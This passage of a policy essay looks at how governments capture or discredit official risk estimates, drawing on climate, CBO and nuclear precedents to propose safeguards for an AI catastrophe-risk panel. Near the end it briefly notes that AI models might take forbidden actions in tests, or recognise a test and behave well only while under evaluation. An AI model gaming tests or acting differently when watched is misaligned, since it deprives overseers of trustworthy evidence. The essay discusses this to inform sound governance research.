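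A harm with no dollar value counts as zero in a cost-benefit analysis. Agencies still estimate the cost of regulations in dollars, and those estimates also depend on guesses about technology and economic growth, though usually over shorter periods. Clark's objection would be more convincing if he had applied it to costs as well as benefits. In March 2025, Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, gave a simpler reason for revisiting the number. According to the EPA, he said it had advanced the previous government's climate agenda "in a way that imposed major costs".

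The number was also easy to abolish because a president could do it by executive order, without a hearing or a vote in Congress. EPRI (2021), the electricity industry's research institute, thought earlier governments had added to the instability by releasing new values in final rules without first inviting comment, and by not addressing known weaknesses in the method. The working group pointed out that the public had commented on its values in dozens of rulemakings and in a separate consultation in 2013.

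### The equivalent choices in an AI estimate

A government that inherited an unwelcome estimate of AI risk could change the period it covers, its definition of catastrophe or its assumptions about policy without changing the experts' reasoning.

Imagine an official estimate that, under present policies, AI has a 6% chance of killing more than a million people in the next 30 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over ten years is

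$$1 - 0.94^{1/3} \approx 2\%$$

so a new government could publish 2% merely by asking about the next decade. If half of that risk comes from people misusing AI, and the government decides to count only AI systems that escape control, the figure falls to 1%. If the government then assumes that companies will keep all their safety promises, and this would halve the risk, it can publish 0.5%. The official figure is now a twelfth of what it was, although no expert has changed their mind.

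Each of these choices is defensible. Ten years is a sensible planning period, misuse may be another ministry's responsibility, and companies may keep their promises. A government that wanted a higher number could make the opposite choices and defend them equally well.

Counting only domestic harm would also change which events qualify as catastrophes, though extinction would qualify either way. A pandemic that killed two million people evenly across the world would kill about 80,000 Americans, so it would not qualify if the definition required a million American deaths.

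Officials would apply a discount rate if they converted the probability into money. At 2% a year, they would count about 37% of the harm from a catastrophe 50 years away. At 7%, they would count about 3%. The choice of rate would matter less to people who expect any catastrophe within a decade, because even at 7% officials would count about half the harm from a catastrophe 10 years away.

### Commissioning a rival assessment

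A government can also get a second opinion from experts it chooses. In 2025 the US Energy Department commissioned a climate report from five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about the dangers of warming. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed.

The EPA relied on a draft of the report in 2025 when it proposed repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it said it was not relying on the report.

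States, cities and environmental groups suing over the repeal say the EPA replaced the report with a new analysis whose methods and data nobody outside the agency had seen. In a July motion quoted in Menton (2026), *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they call the report's five authors "a cherry-picked group of climate skeptics" and say a federal court found that the group had broken transparency laws. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, considers the authors leading experts and the complaint trivial.

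The department had disbanded the group by then, but the group's report had already helped the EPA start the process. Critics spent months answering a document that the EPA then said it did not need. Whatever the EPA intended, a rival assessment only has to keep a question open to be effective, as with the tobacco companies' research.

The litigation has moved slowly. Opponents of the repeal first sued on 18 February. Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) reports that in April the court set deadlines for procedural motions but not for the main arguments. By mid-August the court still had no schedule for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Both sources are partisan, and Menton suspects that the repeal's opponents want to delay a ruling until a Democratic president might take office in 2029. Chemnick's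 *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026) reports that environmental and public health groups also sued in June over the procedure the EPA had followed. In September the EPA scrapped limits on greenhouse gases from power plants and suggested that it should not regulate those emissions at all, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*.

Trump was able to end the social cost of carbon on his first day back in office because it was a figure agencies used, with no legal force of its own. The endangerment finding did have legal force, so the EPA needed more than a year to repeal it and must still defend the repeal in court. Legal force would also make an AI risk estimate harder to withdraw, but it would give companies more reason to challenge the estimate.

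A government that wanted a rival AI estimate could recruit authors more easily than the Energy Department did. Climate scientists who doubt the danger are a small minority, but AI experts disagree so widely that a minister could choose five eminent people who put the risk below 0.1%, or five who put it above 20%. The minister might sincerely believe that the first panel had unfairly excluded them.

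### Refusing to welcome a report

Governments can lower a report's standing without challenging anything in it. At the UN climate talks in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report and would agree only to "note" it, although governments had requested the report in 2015. American officials said that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it.

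The talks work by consensus, so four countries were enough to block the sentence. After a public outcry, negotiators settled on welcoming the report's "timely completion" but not its findings.

The dispute changed nothing in the report and probably brought it more attention. But such wording matters when later negotiators want to base a decision on a scientific finding. If governments had only noted an official AI estimate, a country could argue that they had never accepted it as the basis for a risk budget.

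### Delaying a report

For more than a year, governments have argued about when the IPCC should finish its seventh assessment. The European Union, Japan and others want it in time for the 2028 global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* reports that China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya resisted a faster timetable.

Delegates meeting in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025 negotiated for more than 38 hours straight on the last day without agreeing. Merner (2025), who attended for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for climate action, writes in *Delays and Disagreements* that some small delegations had to leave before the end because they could not afford to stay. In December 2025, French diplomats said that Saudi Arabia and India were pushing for publication in 2029 (Thomet, 2025, *To counter climate denial,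 UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role*).

Saudi Arabia sells oil, so its critics suspect it wants the report to miss the stocktake. But countries with no such interest have good reasons to want more time. Only 35% of the last assessment's authors came from developing countries. Those countries' governments often have small teams in which the same people write and review, and a rushed schedule would favour countries with more staff and more published research. India argued that "haste leads to shoddy work." Others in the developing world disagree. Youba Sokona of Mali, a former IPCC vice-chair, called for a faster timetable, and small island states want the report to be both inclusive and on time.

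Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, because a government that wants to delay the report for its own benefit can support the countries that need more time. Even a one-year delay would make the report miss the 2028 stocktake, and the next one is not until 2033.

A year's delay would do even more harm to an AI estimate. The UN Panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the agents in use when the delayed estimate came out could handle tasks three to eight times as long as the agents the experts had assessed could. Opponents could delay the estimate and then dismiss it as out of date.

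### Leaving the body

The United States did not attend the Hangzhou meeting. The Trump administration stopped Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, from going, although she co-chaired the IPCC's working group on mitigation. It also ended the contract for the staff who supported that group, to which the Biden administration had committed about $1.5 million a year. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

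American scientists still take part in the IPCC's work. Its chair, Jim Skea, told Thomet that nearly 50 of them attended a meeting of authors near Paris in December 2025. Observer organisations, such as universities and campaign groups, had nominated them, and American philanthropies paid for their travel. This keeps their expertise in the report, but opponents can now say that donors chose the American authors.

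A government that leaves the IPCC also loses its say in the sentence-by-sentence approval of the panel's summaries, so staying works better if it wants to soften a summary. Leaving makes more sense if it wants to be able to say it had no part in the report.

### Treating a revision as a confession

In 2026 climate researchers retired RCP8.5, their most extreme scenario of future emissions, which assumed that the world would burn far more coal. Researchers fed this assumption into climate models to see what would follow, and its creators had attached no probability to it. The world has since moved away from that path, partly because clean energy has grown.

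On 16 May Trump posted that the UN's climate panel had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* reports that the Fox News host Greg Gutfeld then said the United Nations had "rescinded all dire predictions" about the climate, and that a guest on Fox Business said climate scientists should lose their funding. Media Matters is a liberal group that campaigns against conservative media, but it gives dates and programmes for the quotations.

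The critics were partly right. Many researchers had treated the extreme scenario as a forecast, which Pielke had complained about for years. But dropping an unlikely assumption about coal does not change how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. National Review's editors, who called the revision a defeat for alarmism, conceded that people could also read it as a justification of climate policy.

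The same could happen to an AI panel whose warning helped to reduce the danger. If the panel cut its estimate from 4% to 2% because governments had adopted safeguards, its opponents would say the original 4% had been scaremongering. If it raised the estimate, they could say the experts kept changing their minds. A panel that foresaw this might leave an outdated estimate in place, which would give its critics a stronger argument.

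### The United States and the AI assessments

The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, but not the second, published in February 2026. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the second, including China, Britain and the European Union. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version. The Commerce Department, which the first report had named, did not explain the decision when a journalist asked.

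Officials may have objected to something in the report, or they may have been following a wider policy of withdrawing from international cooperation. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization only weeks before. Different wording could probably win back American support only if officials had objected to the report itself.

The US government voted against the UN Panel but still sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where the Panel presented its report. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. Strickland emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. The European Union's representative spoke in favour of a credible and independent scientific baseline.

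American officials are also assessing AI risks themselves. An executive order that Trump signed in June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. It sets up a classified process to decide which models qualify, and it rules out compulsory licences. The Commerce Department's AI centre also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The American government could therefore learn more about the danger than any international panel without endorsing a public estimate of it.

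The United States and China are both building alternatives to the UN process. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Neither group has announced plans to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but either could commission a rival figure.

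### What a rejected estimate is worth

Without US participation, an official estimate could hardly support a global risk budget. Suppose the estimate is 4%, the ceiling is 2%, and each country's share of the risk matches its share of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. The United States has 75% of that power, so even if every other country stopped developing AI, the remaining risk would be 3%, still above the ceiling. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a better measure would change the conclusion only if it produced a very different US share.

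The estimate would also be less accurate if American companies and officials withheld evidence from the panel. Companies might still cooperate voluntarily, as several did when they reviewed drafts of the International AI Safety Report. But they could stop at any time, and a government hostile to the panel might encourage them to.

Other authorities could still use the estimate if Washington stopped using it. After Trump cut the social cost of carbon in his first term, California, Minnesota, New York and other states kept using the old federal figure, and Germany used a figure of about $220 a tonne, Quartz reported in 2020. The European Union could similarly rely on an AI estimate in deciding which American models to allow on its market. The estimate would then still have some influence on American companies, because they want to sell in Europe.

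Rejection may also be temporary. Biden's officials were able to restore the social cost of carbon within weeks because the old values, models and documents still existed. A later American government could adopt an AI estimate that the current one had rejected, but only if other countries had kept funding updates, because a four-year-old estimate would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

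## Which safeguards reduce capture, and what they cost

Governments have abandoned several unwelcome official numbers, but the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has published such numbers for more than 50 years. It estimates what bills would cost and how large the federal deficit will be. Presidents of both parties have attacked it, but none has abolished it, so its rules are a good starting point for designing an AI risk panel.

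### How the Congressional Budget Office has lasted

Congress created the CBO in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director for a four-year term, after hearing from both chambers' budget committees. The law requires them to choose without regard to party. Either chamber can dismiss the director by resolution.

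When different parties control the House and Senate, both have to accept the choice of Congressional Budget Office director. In 2023 a Republican Speaker and a Democratic president pro tempore reappointed Phillip Swagel, an economist who had worked for George W. Bush, according to the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023).

CBO directors have also disappointed the party that chose them. Two Republicans appointed Keith Hall in 2015. Two years later his office estimated that the House Republicans' health bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured, and the White House budget director asked whether the CBO had outlived its usefulness. EconoFact's *Has the day of the Congressional Budget Office come and gone?* (2017) notes that the office had earlier contradicted Jimmy Carter on energy, Ronald Reagan on balancing the budget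 and Bill Clinton on the cost of health care.

Joint appointment can be slow. After a director left in April 1987, acting directors ran the office for nearly two years. Swagel's term ends on 3 January 2027, though he may stay until Congress appoints a successor.

Support in Congress may protect the CBO more than these rules do. In 2017 members of both parties expressed concern about the White House's criticism of the office, according to E&E News' *Attacks on CBO raise fears on Capitol Hill*. In June 2025 the CBO estimated that President Trump's tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, and this time much of the criticism came from Congress itself. The House majority leader called the CBO "a referee that tries to sack our quarterback". Philip Joyce, who wrote a history of the office, complains in an article quoted by Econbrowser that the budget committees no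 longer defend it as they used to.

The CBO publishes its forecasting errors every year, along with the data so that others can check them. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection of 2025 revenue was too low by $334 billion, or 6%, which is about the average error for its projections since 1983. Outsiders can use this record to check the office for bias, but they can also use it to discredit the office. RealClearMarkets (2026) cited the report as proof that the forecasts are "almost always wrong". Any forecast of revenue to the nearest billion will be wrong, so the size and direction of the errors are more informative.

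### How politicians get round the CBO

The CBO must assume that current laws will stay as they are, so if a tax cut expires next year, the CBO counts the cost of extending it. In 2025 Senate Republicans wanted to make Trump's 2017 tax cuts permanent, and Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, had the CBO score the bill against a different baseline. Under that baseline the tax cuts would continue anyway, so the score showed no cost for extending them.

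*Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (Swagel, 2025) found that the tax section would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over ten years against the usual baseline, but reduce them by $0.3 trillion against Graham's. The Senate voted to let Graham's method stand. Nobody had interfered with the CBO's economics, and the only defence the office had left was to publish the estimate against the usual baseline as well.

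Congress can also lower a bill's official cost by writing it to fit the estimating method. The House set some of its tax cuts to expire, though a later Congress can extend them. The cuts would have cost $3.7 trillion as written but $5.2 trillion if permanent, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Senate Proposes $4.2 Trillion of Tax Cuts*.

Governments under an AI risk budget could do this in reverse. A country might pass a strict AI law that takes effect in 2032, have the estimators count it as current policy, and then repeal it in 2031.

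### Separating promoters from assessors

When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and nuclear research and promotion to another agency. Separating these roles stops an agency from editing a risk study to protect its own programme, as the old commission had tried to do.

Separating regulation from promotion had mixed results. Many of the staff moved to the new NRC, which published the reactor study's slanted summary and stood by it for more than three years. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island still found traces of the old promotional outlook at the NRC. But keeping the two jobs together may be worse. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the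 regulators and the plant's owner.

Separating risk assessment from promotion makes the assessment harder, because the people who promote a technology usually understand it best and have the equipment to study it. The American centre that tests advanced AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. Moving it out would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but companies might then give it less access.

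### Conflict-of-interest rules

The IPCC had no general conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. In 2010 it was criticized for a false claim about melting Himalayan glaciers and for its chair's work advising energy companies. The chair said he had given the money away and had been cleared. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. InterAcademy Council (2010) recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for everyone who writes or manages the reports, and limiting the chair to one assessment.

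The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011) distinguishes conflict of interest from bias. People have a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's contents. A strongly held opinion is only a bias, which the policy addresses by appointing people with other opinions. By this standard, an AI panel member who owned shares in Anthropic would have a conflict, while one who had warned of extinction for 20 years would have a bias that the panel should balance by including sceptics.

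The policy covers current interests, such as a pending job application, but not the possibility that someone might apply later. This gap would matter a lot for AI, because a member who hoped to join an AI company after the panel finished would have nothing to declare. A panel could close the gap by making members promise not to take such jobs for two years, though some good candidates would then refuse to serve.

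There is little evidence that the policy has changed what the IPCC writes. Crippa and Bayer found that eleven years after its adoption, authors were still more receptive to comments from their own countries' governments. If career hopes explain that pattern, disclosure forms would not reveal it.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also exclude people who know the technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. If the Panel published a median estimate and those four gave the lowest figures, excluding them would move the median up only two places in the ranked list of estimates. That is a modest gain, and the Panel would lose four people who may have seen systems the other members have not.

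### Assured funding

Assured funding would prevent a repeat of what happened to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science since the 1970s. In 1995 a new majority in Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed, although the law that created it remained in force.

The CBO also depends on yearly appropriations. *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027* (Swagel, 2026) requests $76.3 million, mostly for salaries. The CBO has probably survived partly because Congress needs its cost estimates to apply its own budget rules, whereas legislators could manage without reports on technology.

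An endowment would be safer than yearly grants. A panel that cost a tenth as much as the CBO and spent 4% of its endowment each year would need about $190 million. But governments could not easily stop paying a panel that had become lazy or captured. A fixed term of perhaps ten years, with a public review before renewal, would limit that risk.

### Fixing the question and the formula in advance

The Environmental Protection Agency changed its confidence interval late in its work on passive smoking, and a judge criticized the agency for it. A panel can avoid this charge by publishing its question, its definition of catastrophe and its pooling rule before it collects any estimates. A government that later wants a different rule then has to ask for the change openly.

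The best evidence that such commitments work comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other research practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it very likely explains part of it.

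A fixed question can become less useful when policy changes. In January 2025 the CBO had to assume that existing tariffs would continue. The government then raised them. The CBO's projection from that month understated the year's revenue by $203 billion, and the tariff increases account for about half of that. An estimate of AI risk "under present laws" would also be off whenever the laws changed, and critics would call the difference an error.

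AI also changes faster than tax law, so a definition written in 2027 might be out of date by 2029. A panel could revise the question but keep answering the old one for two or three more editions. Readers could then see how much of any change in the estimate came from the new wording.

### Publishing individual estimates and dissent

If a panel published its members' answers, anyone could calculate the estimate each pooling rule would give, so nobody could accuse the panel of using a formula to conceal what its members thought. Readers could also check whether members with company ties gave lower estimates than the rest, and whether the panel's estimate changed because members revised their views or because governments replaced some of them.

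It is harder to decide whether to attach members' names to their answers. A named member has to defend an extreme answer, but an employer or government can also punish her for it. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that newer members came better prepared, but also conformed more.

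Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has published each policymaker's interest rate forecast as an unlabelled dot on a chart. An AI panel could publish its members' risk estimates the same way, which would protect the members and still let outsiders recalculate the result. Outsiders could not test for company bias unless the panel labelled the dots by background, and with only four technology company employees among 40 members, that label would nearly identify them. Campaigners would quote the highest dot and their opponents the lowest, whether or not the dots were labelled.

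A panel could also let members publish signed dissents, since numbers alone don't show why people disagree. Dissents would make it harder for a majority to suppress a minority's view, whether the minority is more alarmed or less. The UN Panel notes that no member has to endorse every point of its July report, but this is a weak substitute because readers can't tell who disagreed or about what.

Governments that want to delay will quote dissents. In the early negotiations over acid rain, Britain said the evidence was too inconclusive to justify action, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral et al., 2018). A panel could reduce the damage by requiring dissenters to answer the same question as everyone else, rather than make a general objection such as "The science is not mature", which could justify any policy. Others can examine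 an answer such as "I would say 0.2% to 1%, because monitoring works better than my colleagues think."

### A legal right to company data

None of these rules helps if the panel sees only what AI companies choose to publish. One case provides direct evidence that access can change an assessment. METR came to doubt Anthropic's monitoring because of examples the company had withheld from publication. The CBO has a statutory right to obtain data from federal agencies, so it does not have to bargain for it.

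A panel with such a right would be an attractive target for spies. In November 2025 the CBO confirmed that hackers had broken into its systems, and a frontier AI company's training methods would be worth far more to a thief than a draft cost estimate. The US government is also very unlikely to let experts nominated by China or Russia read American companies' files, and the Chinese government is very unlikely to let American nominees read Chinese companies' files.

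A more realistic arrangement would have each country's safety institute collect the data under national law and send the results to the panel in a common format. The panel would then depend on governments instead of companies for its evidence, which would help mainly where a government's interests differ from those of its companies.

### Several panels at once

Governments could also appoint three panels and agree to use the middle estimate. A company that wanted to control the result would then have to capture two of them. If its chance of capturing each panel is *p*, and the panels are independent, its chance of controlling the middle estimate is

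$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

When *p* is 20%, this is about 10%, half the risk with one panel. When *p* is 60%, it is about 65%, slightly worse than with one panel. Extra panels therefore help only where capture is already fairly unlikely.

Multiple panels help only if they are independent of each other. Three panels that recruited from the same few laboratories, read the same company reports and shared a chair would tend to fail together. Bengio is already involved in both existing AI assessments.

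More panels would take up more of experts' time, and there are far fewer experts on AI catastrophe than on climate. The InterAcademy Council warned in 2010 that even the IPCC's growing workload might eventually exceed what scientists could manage. More panels would also give politicians more numbers to choose from. If three panels estimated the risk at 1%, 2% and 5%, a minister could quote whichever figure suited her, unless a treaty had already specified that only the middle one counted.

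### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that scientific advice influences policy when people find it credible, legitimate and relevant. Advice is credible when it rests on sound evidence, legitimate when people with different interests consider the process fair, and relevant when it answers a question that decision-makers have. Cash and colleagues warned that efforts to improve one of these often damage the others.

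The IPCC's approval sessions add legitimacy but put some credibility at risk. The UN Panel controls its own text, which protects its credibility but leaves governments free to say they never agreed to the wording.

Governments argued over this trade-off when they created the UN Panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and to have more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They compromised on a vague resolution that left the Panel to write its own rules. Almost everyone wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies.

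The CBO gets attention in a third way, through congressional rules that require its estimates. Congress does not approve the estimates, but because of these rules legislators cannot simply ignore them. The drawback is that legislators put their effort into changing the question, as Graham did.

Proposals for AI assessment bodies have mostly tried to avoid the trade-off. Suleyman and Cuéllar (2023), with several co-authors, proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the IPCC. They left long-term funding and ways of "escaping politicization" for further discussion. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, which raised the question of who should design such a panel.

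In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pouget and Dennis (2024) favoured having the UN lead a broad assessment with wide political participation while independent scientists wrote a narrower one on advanced AI. Governments have since adopted roughly this arrangement with the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report. The UN body can focus on legitimacy while the scientists focus on credibility, but the arrangement does not settle which of them should issue a probability. The scientists could produce one sooner, but most governments would have less reason to accept it.

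In 2026 Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, put more emphasis on procedure. He argued that the UN Panel needs to be open about how it makes its rules, show that it follows them independently, and use rigorous methods to choose evidence and review drafts. This would require few resources, and the Panel could do it without asking governments for anything.

None of these designs can guarantee that governments will act. Andresen and colleagues reviewed scientific committees in six environmental agreements and concluded that the committees' design matters but is "seldom decisive". Governments followed scientific advice less when political conflict and scientific uncertainty were high. Scientists warned in 1900 that whalers were killing too many large whales, but whaling kept growing. Ozone was a rare case where scientific advice succeeded. Political conflict and uncertainty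 are both high for AI catastrophe, so even a well-protected estimate might have little effect.

### Alternatives to a single probability

A panel could avoid many of these fights by not publishing a single probability. The InterAcademy Council's review partly supports this. It found that IPCC authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. It recommended numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and formal methods of collecting expert judgement where practical. A panel can define an AI catastrophe precisely enough, but many scientists would say it lacks sufficient evidence.

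The most modest alternative is to publish a range, such as 0.5% to 4%, which conveys the uncertainty better than a figure of 2%. One new member is less likely to change the range greatly if the panel leaves out the most extreme answers. But a treaty with a ceiling would still have to pick a single number from the range.

Severity tiers go further by replacing the number with a rating. A panel might rate the risk from each country's AI industry as low (under 1% per decade), moderate (1% to 5%) or high. Experts who could not agree on 1.5% or 3% could agree on "moderate", and small changes in the panel's membership usually wouldn't change the rating. But a risk budget limits the total risk, which can't be calculated precisely from tiers. If ten countries were each rated low and their risks were independent, the combined risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10%. A country that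 cut its risk from 4.9% to 1.1% would still be rated moderate, while one whose risk rose from 0.9% to 1.1% would move up a tier.

A third option is to report measurable indicators, such as the length of tasks AI agents can complete or how often they take forbidden actions in tests. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% can agree on these measurements. Forecasts of extinction can never give the panel a track record, but it could build one by forecasting next year's indicator values and publishing its errors, as the CBO does.

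Governments could enforce limits on indicators directly. For example, they could ban the release of any model that takes a forbidden action in more than one in 1,000 test runs. A developer would need about 3,000 test runs without a forbidden action to show with 95% confidence that its model met the limit. But developers would train their models to pass, and a model that recognised the test might behave well only during the test.

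Such a treaty would limit particular behaviours and leave the total risk unknown. It could not let a country accept more danger from cyberattacks in return for less from biological weapons, because that exchange requires a common unit, the probability of catastrophe. Negotiators who chose a limit of one in 1,000 over one in 10,000 would still be guessing at that probability, but nobody could challenge the guess because they would not have to write it down.
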